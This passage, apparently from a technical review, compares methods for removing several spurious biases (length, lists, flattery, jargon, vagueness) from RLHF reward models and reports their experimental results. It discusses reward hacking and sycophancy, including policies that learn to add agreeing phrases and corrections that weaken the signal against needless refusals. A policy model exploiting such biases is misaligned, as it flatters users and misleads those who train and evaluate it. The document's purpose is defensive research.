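The simplest way to correct for several biases at once is to choose training pairs so that none of the named features predicts which answer wins. Suppose a developer has 120 pairs in which the two answers are equally good. In each pair, one answer is short and has no list, and the other is longer, has a list, or both.

| The other answer | Pairs | Other answer wins | Short plain answer wins |
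|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no list | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Short, with a list | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Long, with a list | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The two answers differ in length in 80 pairs, and the longer one wins 40 of them. In 80 pairs, exactly one of the two answers has a list, and that answer also wins 40 times. Both features look balanced, and a linear reward model with one bonus for length and one for lists would learn zero for each.

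Long answers with a list beat short plain ones 75% of the time. A neural network can learn this by giving long answers with a list a bonus of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, and subtracting the same amount from answers that are only long or only have a list. Best-of-N selection would then favour long answers with a list, although auditing either feature alone would show no bias.

The developer can remove the pattern by balancing each row, for example by keeping ten wins and ten losses from each. That discards half the data, and the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of features. With $D$ yes-or-no features there are $2^D$ kinds of answer, and $2^D(2^D-1)/2$ kinds of pair whose answers differ in at least one feature. Two features give 6 kinds of pair, five give 496, and ten give 523,776. If 75,000 pairs were spread evenly, there would be about 150 examples of each kind with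 five features, but only one example for every seven kinds with ten. Correlated features make the shortage worse because some combinations hardly ever occur.

Balancing every row is also wrong if the pattern reflects quality. For example, a list may help the reader of a long answer but clutter a short one. If so, the annotators' choices contain information that the reward model should keep.

### Weighting the groups in an image classifier

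Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Multiple Biases through the Lens of Multi-task Learning*, grouped training images by which of the listed cues agree with the image's class and which contradict it. This gives $2^D$ groups for $D$ cues. Each group contains images from every class, so there are fewer groups than if they had also split by class.

Images that contradict every cue are the rarest. In UrbanCars, images that contradict both cues make up 0.25% of the training data. If there were three equally strong cues, still independent given the class, only one image in 8,000 would contradict all of them. With five, it would be one in 3.2 million.

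Training minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses, $\sum_g \alpha_g L_g$, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The weights cannot simply minimise this sum as well, because they would shift towards whichever group is already easiest. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second term:

$$\sum_g \alpha_g L_g + \lambda\,\Big\lVert \sum_g \alpha_g \nabla L_g \Big\rVert^2$$

The gradient $\nabla L_g$ is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises group $g$'s loss fastest. The second term adjusts only the weights, favouring those that make these gradients cancel out. When they cancel completely, no small change to the network can reduce every group's loss at once. This condition, called Pareto stationarity, doesn't guarantee that the groups end up with equal accuracy.

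The method was tested on celebrity photographs. The classifier had to recognise high cheekbones, and the misleading cues were gender and age. The table shows accuracy in per cent. GroupDRO is an older method that increases the weight on the groups with the highest training loss.

| Training | Both cues agree | Only age contradicts | Only gender contradicts | Both contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
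| Standard | 91.0 | 84.4 | 50.1 | 30.3 |
| Equal group weights | 76.6 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 79.7 |
| GroupDRO | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Adaptive weights | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |

Equal weights remove most of the bias, and adaptive weights add about five points on average. GroupDRO did worse on images that contradict both cues because the network quickly learned the few training examples of that kind. Their training loss fell, so GroupDRO reduced their weight.

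On a second dataset, of digits with misleading colours on the left and right, the new method correctly classified 48.1% of the images that contradict both cues, compared with 20.8% for standard training and 52.3% for GroupDRO. The method makes no assumption about how the cues depend on each other, but it needs enough examples in every group. Kim and colleagues did not test it on reward models. A direct adaptation to preference data would need up to $3^D$ groups for $D$ features, because each feature can favour the winner, favour the loser or be equal in both answers.

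*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, which introduced UrbanCars, proposes a last-layer ensemble that doesn't need natural examples of every combination. The method alters the training images to break each named cue, for instance by swapping the background, and trains a separate output layer for each kind of alteration on top of a shared network. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration an image resembles, and this estimate sets the weight of each output layer. On UrbanCars, the ensemble reduced reliance on both cues without making either one worse. It needs no labels for the cues, but the developer must be able to alter each cue without changing the class, which is easy with images made of pasted parts but harder when the cue is an answer's confident tone.

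### Penalising the information that a score carries about each bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a penalty for each bias to the reward model's loss without changing the data. Their method, DIR, penalises mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent, so it detects curved relationships that a correlation can miss.

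For each pair, a label $b$ records the bias, for example 1 if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and 0 if not. DIR aims to maximise

$$I(\text{preference};\ \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\ b)$$

Maximising a lower bound on the first term amounts to ordinary Bradley-Terry training. For the second term, a small classifier $q$ tries to predict $b$ from $\Delta h$, the difference between the last-layer activations of the two answers. Over a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

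$$\mathcal{L}_b = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

The first part measures how probable the pair's own label is according to the classifier, and the second measures how probable the labels in the batch are on average. If the activations contain no information about the bias, the two are equal and the penalty is zero. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would reward the bias, but the text makes clear that training should reduce this quantity.) Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier does worse. A weak classifier can make a bias look smaller than it is.

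For two biases, DIR adds two penalties, each with its own classifier:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda_{\text{length}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} + \lambda_{\text{flattery}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flattery}}$$

This handles linear dependence, such as the dependence between length and confidence in the earlier example, because a linear score that has zero covariance with both features can't contain a bonus for either.

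Separate penalties can still miss a bias towards a combination of features. In the table of 120 pairs, the network that favours long lists gives the winner a higher score in 75% of cases whether or not the winner is longer, and the same is true whether or not it has a list. Neither label alone predicts the score gap, so neither penalty has anything to remove. A single classifier predicting both labels together would detect the pattern, but it would need $2^D$ classes for $D$ biases.

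Li, Cheng and colleagues tested length and flattery together on a human-labelled preference dataset. In 40% or 80% of the pairs, they added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one answer, which was the chosen answer 70% of the time. The flattery test measures accuracy when the wrong answer opens with that sentence.

| Training | Score-length correlation (40% / 80%) | Flattery test, % (40% / 80%) | RM-Bench overall, % (40% / 80%) |
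|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.481 / 0.467 | 82.6 / 79.7 | 67.3 / 65.8 |
| Length penalty only | 0.424 / 0.408 | – | 68.4 / 68.5 |
| Flattery penalty only | – | 88.6 / 86.2 | – |
| Both penalties | 0.445 / 0.424 | 84.4 / 85.1 | 70.0 / 68.9 |

Using both penalties gave the best overall accuracy, but each bias fell less than it did under its own penalty alone. With 80% of pairs altered, joint training kept 74% of the reduction in the length correlation and 83% of the gain on the flattery test. With 40% altered, it kept 63% of the length reduction and 30% of the flattery gain. Losing most of the flattery gain with 40% altered suggests that the penalties interfere with each other, although the results include no measure of variation between runs. Li, Cheng and colleagues deny that the penalties conflict and call the result a controlled trade-off.

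The experiment also provides little evidence about dependent biases. The probability of adding the sentence doesn't depend on the answer's length, and the sentence adds only four words, so flattery and length are almost independent in the altered data.

Another experiment placed two format biases in one dataset. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the label wrongly favored a bold answer over an identical plain one, and in 1.4% it wrongly favored a list. A standard reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points on one part of RewardBench and rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on the other three.

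The strength of the penalty matters when a feature is partly informative. If longer answers are better on average, an accurate reward model will show a larger score gap when the chosen answer is the longer one, and DIR penalises that too. In the experiments on length alone, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% on the Hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer. On the Easy part, where style favours the right answer, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9%.

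### Matching score distributions across feature values

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, proposed a related penalty earlier the same year. It starts from counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer's score should stay the same if only the spurious feature changes. Testing this directly requires two versions of each answer that differ only in that feature. The penalty enforces a weaker condition, that the score should be independent of the feature, which follows from counterfactual invariance under the paper's causal assumptions.

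They divide the answers into bins, for example by length, and penalise differences between the distributions of scores in any two bins:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over all functions in a chosen family. With a suitable family, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

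The unconditional form compares all answers in each bin, while the conditional form compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected only with rejected ones. The difference matters when a feature predicts which answer is chosen. In their flattery test, Wang, Zhao and colleagues added an agreeing phrase to the correct answer in 80% of pairs and to the wrong answer in the rest. A perfect reward model that gave 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones would average 0.8 on answers with the phrase and 0.2 on answers without it. The unconditional form would penalise this model for being accurate, but the conditional form would not, because chosen answers all score 1 and rejected answers all score 0, with or without the phrase.

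The results fit this reasoning. After reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional form reduced this share to 62.6%, and the conditional form reduced it to 19.8%.

The conditional form also has a weakness when annotators share the bias. If they favour long answers, a long answer can win with slightly lower quality than a short one needs. Longer answers are then worse on average within both the chosen and rejected groups. Forcing equal scores for long and short answers within each group would therefore leave some of the length bonus in place. The flattery test avoids this problem because the phrase didn't influence which answer counted as correct.

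The conditional form also did not always preserve accuracy. In a test on film reviews that mention music, it reduced a measure of bias from 13.5 to 2.9 but lowered the accuracy of sentiment predictions from 74.0% to 55.7%. The unconditional form reduced the bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88.4%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested length and flattery in separate experiments. Their closest test of several biases at once was on demographics. They sorted many attributes into 60 bins and trained against all of them together. The table shows how strongly each attribute affected the trained policy's decisions when questions only implied it, and lower values are better.

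| Reward model | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Conditional | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| Unconditional | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |

Both forms lowered the average effect, but the conditional form increased the effect of gender by almost half. A single penalty that covers several attributes can therefore increase the bias from one of them without this showing in the average.

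To make scores independent of a combination of features, the developer needs a bin for each combination of their values. Ten length bins and four yes-or-no features give 160 bins and 12,720 pairs of bins to compare. A training batch of a few hundred answers would leave many bins with one answer or none.

### Pooling rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues make their additional training pairs by taking existing pairs in which neither answer shows the bias and having GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected answer.

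They pooled 500 such pairs for each of three biases, length, jargon and vagueness, and fine-tuned four reward models on all 1,500 pairs. The table shows skew, the share of test pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature, averaged over the four models. The figures for training on one bias alone come from subtracting the reported changes from the original rates.

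| Feature | Before | Trained on this bias alone | Trained on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | 45.2% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 21.7% | Just over 23% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | About 31% | 38.5% |

Pooled training removed a little over half of the excess preference for length and most of the excess for jargon, measured against people, who preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. It reduced disagreement with the human majority by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, compared with 3.4, 17.0 and 22.7 points for training on one bias at a time. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9% on average.

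The weaker result for vagueness could have causes other than interference between the biases. The run on vagueness alone used 1,000 rewritten pairs, twice as many as the pool contained for that bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues also collected human judgements on only 100 pairs per feature, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in length disagreement after single-bias training runs from −17.8 to +11.0 points.

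The answer with the feature loses in every pair, so these pairs push the model towards penalising the feature rather than ignoring it, and adding more pairs strengthens that push. The risk is overcorrection. When models were trained separately against two other features, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, though neither rise was statistically significant. The original models had favoured structure about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often, so there was no excess to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues left both features out of the pool, so the successful joint result covers only the three biases that had already responded well to separate training.

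Each rewrite is meant to change one feature and keep everything else the same. This helps to separate correlated biases, because the pool contains long answers without extra jargon and jargon-heavy answers without extra length. But neither the pool nor the tests contain rewrites that deliberately combine two features, so a reward model could do well on all three tests and still favour answers that are both long and vague.

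### Training on ties

Pairs of equally good answers offer a way to teach indifference instead of a penalty. Moya and co-authors presented a method based on such ties at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The basic idea follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If neither answer should win, a natural loss counts each as the winner half the time:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d) \approx \log 2 + \frac{d^2}{8}$$

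Here $d$ is the difference between the two scores, and the approximation holds when $d$ is small. The loss is lowest when the scores are equal, so training on ties between padded and concise answers of the same quality pushes a length penalty towards zero as readily as a length bonus.

When several biases are present, the result depends on how the features vary together across the ties. Suppose the score contains bonuses $a$ for length and $b$ for confidence, and a tied pair differs by $\Delta L$ in length and $\Delta C$ in confidence. The score difference is then $d = a\,\Delta L + b\,\Delta C$. If $\Delta L$ and $\Delta C$ are always equal, any model with $a = -b$ scores every tied pair equally, so the score could reward length and punish confidence by the same amount. If they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, the loss has a unique minimum at zero, but it penalises opposite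 bonuses only 1/199 as much as equal bonuses of the same size. The remedy, as for unstable regressions, is to include pairs in which only one feature changes. To rule out a bias towards combinations of features, the developer also needs ties between long lists and short plain answers.

The answers must also be equal in true reward, not just rated equal by annotators. If annotators rate a padded answer and a better short one as equally good, their length bias has offset the difference in quality, and training on that tie teaches the reward model the same bias.

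### Reweighting existing pairs by their effect on a benchmark

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trace the errors that the developer wants to change back to the training pairs responsible. They train a reward model as usual, then sample many slightly different versions of its weights that still fit the training data well. They record how each version performs on every training pair and on parts of a benchmark. If versions that do well on a particular pair also tend to do well on hard questions, giving that pair more weight in training should improve performance on them.

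They call this estimated effect a susceptibility. For benchmark part $i$ and training pair $j$, it is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on that part of the benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. The developer chooses a target $d\mu$, which lists the desired change in each benchmark loss. Each pair's new weight is then

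$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\chi_j^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}d\mu$$

where $\chi_j$ collects the pair's effects on all parts of the benchmark and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The inverse matrix corrects for correlations between the parts, just as $G^{-1}$ does in the formula for partial reliances. It can also be unstable for the same reason. Wang, Donoway and Murfet note that a regularised inverse would be a more reliable estimate, but they did not try one.

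They applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, using the preference data behind the Skywork reward models and the three parts of RM-Bench. The main target asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. A second target set separate goals for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety question. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

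| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Target for three parts | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Separate goals by subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

The main target reduced the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17 and left overall RM-Bench accuracy almost unchanged. Because the target came from RM-Bench, this isn't an independent test. RewardBench 2 is closer to an independent test, although Wang, Donoway and Murfet also consulted it when choosing targets. Both reweighted models did worse on it.

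The benchmark also limits which biases the method can separate. RM-Bench has three versions of each answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Markdown never appears in a short answer, so the Easy and Hard losses combine length and formatting biases. The new weights mostly reflect length. Their correlation is −0.23 with the difference in word count between the chosen and rejected answers, and −0.07 with bullet points. Among pairs of similar length, the correlation with bullet points disappears, and the correlations with numbered lists and headers nearly disappear. The weights therefore hardly acted on formatting separately from length. But they did more than penalise length, since weights calculated from length alone overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more than the new weights did.

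As a side effect, the main target reduced accuracy on safety questions that deserve a full answer, from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy part. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer is a short refusal, and confirmed it with a further training run. The better answer in these pairs is usually much longer because it helps the user. A correction that favours short winners therefore tends to give these pairs less weight, which weakens the training signal against needless refusals. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the developer can find such mistakes by reading the data.

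About 5% of the pairs received negative weights under the main target. Wang, Donoway and Murfet swapped the chosen and rejected answers in these pairs, so the reward model learned to prefer answers that annotators had rejected. Some of the original labels may have been biased, but a low benchmark loss doesn't show that each reversed label is right.

### Joint and sequential training

None of these experiments compares joint training with sequential training. DIR and the pooled rewrites come closest, because both compare joint training with training against one bias alone. These comparisons show how much of each correction remains when the developer adds another.

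Sequential training could also mean two different things. In one version, the developer trains with a length penalty and then replaces it with a flattery penalty. The length bias can then return during the second stage, especially if the same preference data still favour long answers. In the other version, the developer keeps the length penalty and adds the flattery penalty. The second stage then has the same loss as joint training and differs only in its starting point, so the order can affect the result only if training stops early or settles on a different solution.

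DIR would make the comparison fairly easy, because each penalty has its own strength $\lambda$. A researcher could train five reward models on the same data for the same number of steps: one with both penalties throughout, two that switch from one penalty to the other halfway, and two that add the second penalty halfway. Flattering answers in the data would need to be longer or shorter than the others, so that the two biases depend on each other.

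## Separating quality from biases that nobody has listed

Most of the methods described so far require the developer to name each bias, but a reward model may also favour something that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers have tried to address this in two ways. One is to isolate whatever determines quality, either inside the reward model or in the answers themselves, and ignore the rest without naming it. The other is to search for unlisted biases and add them to the list.

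### Splitting the reward model's representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that converts the reward model's last-layer activation $h$ into two vectors. The 128-dimensional $z^c$ is meant to hold what determines quality, and the 512-dimensional $z^{nc}$ is meant to hold everything else, such as length and tone. The reward head receives only $z^c$.

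This achieves nothing if length ends up in $z^c$, so the loss has several more terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{nc} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed from $z^c$.
- The two KL terms penalise each vector for differing from random noise, which limits how much information about $h$ it can carry.
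- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding $h$ from both vectors together, so information missing from $z^c$ has to go into $z^{nc}$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an extra head that predicts the preferred answer from $z^{nc}$. Training adjusts this head to predict well and adjusts the encoder to make it predict badly, so $z^{nc}$ should end up with nothing that predicts preferences.

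These terms separate information that predicts the annotators' choices from information that doesn't, which is not the same as separating quality from bias. If annotators favour long answers, length predicts their choices, so the preference loss encourages keeping length in $z^c$ and the adversarial term pushes it out of $z^{nc}$. Only the KL term on $z^c$ discourages keeping length there, but it limits the total amount of information regardless of kind, and length is a single number that adds little to it. CausalRM might still reduce biases that reward models exaggerate beyond what the data support, but no term in the loss removes a bias that the labels contain.

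The test results are better than this argument suggests. To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues sorted the preferred solutions to maths problems into bins by length and measured how much the average score varied between bins. To test for flattery, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset, so when only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test data, chosen and rejected answers had the phrase equally often.

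| Reward model | Variation in score across lengths | Accuracy with the phrase, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 59.2 |
| One vector instead of two | 0.14 | 66.8 |
| CausalRM without the adversarial head | 0.13 | 67.3 |
| Penalty of Wang, Zhao and colleagues for the named bias | 0.09 | 67.1 |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.6 |

CausalRM did better than a penalty designed for the specific bias. Compared with training on unaltered data, it lost 1.7 points of accuracy in the phrase test, while the standard model lost 11.4. If the phrase appeared in a random 30% of the test answers, a standard model that always preferred an answer with the phrase to one without it, but was otherwise as accurate as before, would lose about 9 points. The actual loss of 11.4 points suggests that the phrase also kept the model from learning as much about quality.

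It is unclear why CausalRM did not rely on such a simple and useful predictor, because Yang and colleagues tested the scores but not which vector held the phrase. Training a classifier to detect the phrase in each vector would show whether the split works as intended.

Like the pooled correlations discussed earlier, the length test partly reflects differences between prompts, because harder problems often have longer solutions. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would also pass the test. Yang and colleagues therefore took correct solutions and changed only the final answer, from right to wrong. CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases and the standard model's in 65%. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the maths test problems, and the one trained with the standard reward model solved 67.8%.

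These experiments cover length in maths and the phrase in dialogue separately. They don't show what happens when two biases depend on each other, or when a bias is correlated with quality for a good reason.

### What an identifiability guarantee covers

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The separate effects of quality and length are not identifiable when the better answer is always the longer one, as in the earlier case. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that the quality part of a representation is identifiable under certain conditions.

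The learned vector must carry the same information as the true quality attributes, meaning that an invertible function converts one into the other, but the method doesn't have to recover each attribute separately. If the attributes were correctness and relevance, for example, the vector could hold their sum and their difference.

Their first theorem still requires the developer to name a bias. It assumes that hidden factors generate each prompt and answer through an invertible function, so the text preserves all the information in them. The developer chooses a surrogate $S$, such as length or the presence of a phrase. The factors that depend on $S$ form the spurious part $Z_S$, and the factors independent of $S$ form the part to keep, $Z_C$. By the theorem, $Z_C$ is identifiable if $S$ affects the spurious factors strongly enough, meaning that any set of factor values that $Z_C$ alone cannot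 define must have different probabilities under at least two values of $S$.

The theorem allows the factors to depend on one another, but when a bias is correlated with quality, its definition of "spurious" includes part of quality. If longer answers are more thorough, thoroughness depends on length, so it belongs to $Z_S$ and the method discards it. In the earlier example where quality is $u + 0.4L$, the method would keep $u$, just as a joint regression does. The method would also discard confidence if it depended on length, but a bias independent of length would stay in $Z_C$ and count as quality.

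The second theorem uses ratings from several labellers instead of a surrogate. It assumes that each labeller's rating is a weighted sum of some of the factors, plus noise. If one labeller responds to correctness, relevance and length, and another to correctness, relevance and confidence, the factors they share are correctness and relevance. Ng and colleagues prove that the shared factors are identifiable if the labellers' weights vary enough and the factors don't always move together in fixed proportions.

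The shared factors are the quality factors only if two more conditions hold: every labeller responds to every quality factor, and no bias is common to all labellers. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by everyone would be indistinguishable from quality. For example, if every labeller slightly favours answers that agree with the user, agreement is counted as part of quality. Security is left out of quality if even one labeller ignores whether code is secure, because it is then no longer a shared factor.

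This second guarantee holds even when a bias is correlated with quality, as long as the correlation isn't perfect. If the correlation is strong, the method would probably need more data, as in regression. It is harder to ensure that no bias is shared by all labellers, and collecting more ratings from people with the same tastes doesn't help.

Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a named surrogate. On artificial data, the learned and true factors predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. In a flattery test, they varied how often an agreeing phrase accompanied the correct answer. The method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. In the training data, the phrase appeared mostly with correct answers, so correctness and the phrase were statistically dependent. Requiring strict independence from the phrase would therefore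 have removed information about correctness too. The method uses an adjustable penalty instead, which may be why it could keep some of that information.

In another test, the reward model judged whether "positive" or "negative" was the right label for a shoe review. Positive reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The method's worst accuracy was 60%, against 31% for the standard model. But a reward model trained on both $Z_C$ and $Z_S$ reached 55%, so most of the improvement came from the new representation rather than from discarding the spurious part. Discarding it did reduce a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

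Yang and colleagues also prove an identifiability theorem for CausalRM. It assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and that the learned vector has the same distribution in all of them. The training loss doesn't use environments, so it doesn't enforce the second assumption. The first assumption fails if quality changes along with the bias. For example, if one environment has longer answers because a stronger model wrote them, those answers will probably be better too.

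### Editing the attributes that should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Crome, a method that changes the training data. For each prompt, a language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

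Crome also takes pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the pair counts as a tie. In one example, two summaries of a seventeenth-century play become answers to a question about serial communication standards. The reward model should learn to ignore any remaining differences between the two answers, without anyone having to identify those differences.

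Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that editing one attribute may also change spurious ones. In their example about global warming, improving accuracy lengthens the answer by adding explanations of how greenhouse gases trap heat and how darker land surfaces absorb radiation. Making a good answer less accurate could also shorten it. Both kinds of edit would then train the reward model to score longer answers higher.

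The ties can correct this in a simple case. Suppose an edit adds one unit each of evidence and length, and the score gives a bonus of $a$ for relevant evidence and $b$ for length.

| Question | Difference in score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $a + b$ | Edited answer is better |
| Unrelated | $b$ | Tie |

The tie pushes $b$ to zero, so evidence gets all the credit for the preference, although nobody named length as a bias.

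This works only if the length bonus is the same for both questions. A neural network can learn to recognise an unrelated question, score both answers equally in that case, and still reward length whenever the answer fits. This behaviour would be consistent with both kinds of training pair. The same flexibility helps with partly informative features, because the model can still reward a list where it helps the reader.

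To remove the remaining length bonus, the training data need pairs of answers to the original question that differ in length but not in evidence. Crome sometimes produces such pairs by editing answers for conciseness, as it did with the global-warming answer. But this protection depends on conciseness being listed as a quality attribute for that prompt. A developer could instead add a padded version of the original answer, but would then have to name length as a bias.

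Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.3%, with gains of up to 7.1% on reasoning and 12.4% on safety. These figures don't measure how much of the length bonus remained, especially since RewardBench favours short answers. A more direct test would compare an accuracy edit with the original answer padded to the same length.

### Searching for biases in a dataset

UNMASK, the automated search by Ravuru and Srivastava, writes each suspected pattern as a short piece of code. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "more than 300 words". UNMASK then runs each pattern over the data, tests whether it is associated with a label, and repeats the test on held-out examples. It also adjusts for the number of patterns tested, since some would otherwise pass by chance.

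The table shows some of the patterns it found in RewardBench 2. The odds ratio is the odds that an answer is chosen (or rejected) when it has the feature, divided by the odds when it doesn't.

| Part of the benchmark | Feature | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | At least three bold sections | Rejected | 3.5 |
| Factuality | Markdown headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
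| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |

Formatting is associated with rejected answers in Focus and with chosen answers in Factuality, so lowering the score of all formatted answers could improve accuracy on Focus and reduce it on Factuality. Someone also has to judge whether each association reflects bias or quality. In the safety part, apologies are associated with chosen answers partly because refusals often contain an apology and refusing is the right response to some harmful requests.

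An association in the data doesn't show that a model uses the feature. In language inference, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns, rewrote examples to remove them, and checked whether the classifiers' predictions changed. One classifier relied on nine of the ten patterns and another on six. Neither classifier relied on one of the patterns, even though it had an odds ratio of 10. A list of biases therefore has to be rechecked for each model, and again after a model is retrained.

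Dependent features also complicate this check. When several patterns occur in one example, UNMASK removes them together by default, so the change in the prediction may overstate the effect of each. In a dataset of toxic comments, all ten patterns passed this check, but one failed for one classifier when the rewriting removed only that pattern.

### Searching a reward model and retraining it

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for biases in the reward model's own scores. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two answers with different scores and describe what the reward model might be responding to. To test a description, another model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. He, Wu and colleagues then train the explainer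 to prefer descriptions that pass this test.

This training helped, but most descriptions still failed at least one of the two tests. Depending on the models involved, 38% to 48% passed both, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's descriptions.

From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six likely biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating details from the prompt
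- adding loosely related topics
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

These biases depend on one another. He and colleagues illustrate all six by rewriting the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy", and every rewrite except the assertive one is longer than the original. Assertive wording also makes a sentence sound more confident, while statements of uncertainty make it sound less confident.

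To correct the biases, they add one to the rejected answer in a human-labelled pair, leave the chosen answer unchanged, and fine-tune the reward model on the result. The answer with the added feature is always the rejected one, as in the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, so there is the same risk of overcorrection. Five of the six biases add words, so the most likely overcorrection is a penalty on length. Penalising precise uncertainty could also make a reward model less likely to reward a justified caveat.

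He and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows percentage accuracy on two tests of resistance to bias for the original model, the model fine-tuned on ordinary data, and the model fine-tuned on targeted data, in that order.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 62.6 → 65.1 → 70.4 |
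| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 → 76.2 → 78.7 | 69.0 → 70.1 → 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 → 77.6 → 78.0 | 75.8 → 76.4 → 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs contributed more for the first two models but very little for Skywork. General accuracy on a third benchmark changed by less than 2 points in every case.

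The averages don't show some losses in accuracy. After targeted training, Skywork's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.1% on sycophantic answers and by half a point on the style category. Training on ordinary data reduced accuracy on sycophantic answers even more, to 76.2%, so the targeted pairs probably didn't cause that loss. But a developer who ran the search again might now find agreement with the user near the top of the list.

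### Whether discovery and repair can run in circles

Repeating this search and retraining amounts to sequential removal, except that the list grows as the developer goes. In the linear example, a simple result shows when the process makes progress. Let $V$ be the variance of everything in the score that isn't quality, measured on a fixed set of answers. Suppose the developer finds a feature with marginal reliance $m$ and subtracts $\omega m$ times that feature, so that $\omega = 1$ is the ordinary correction. If the feature has variance 1 and quality is unrelated to all the biases, then

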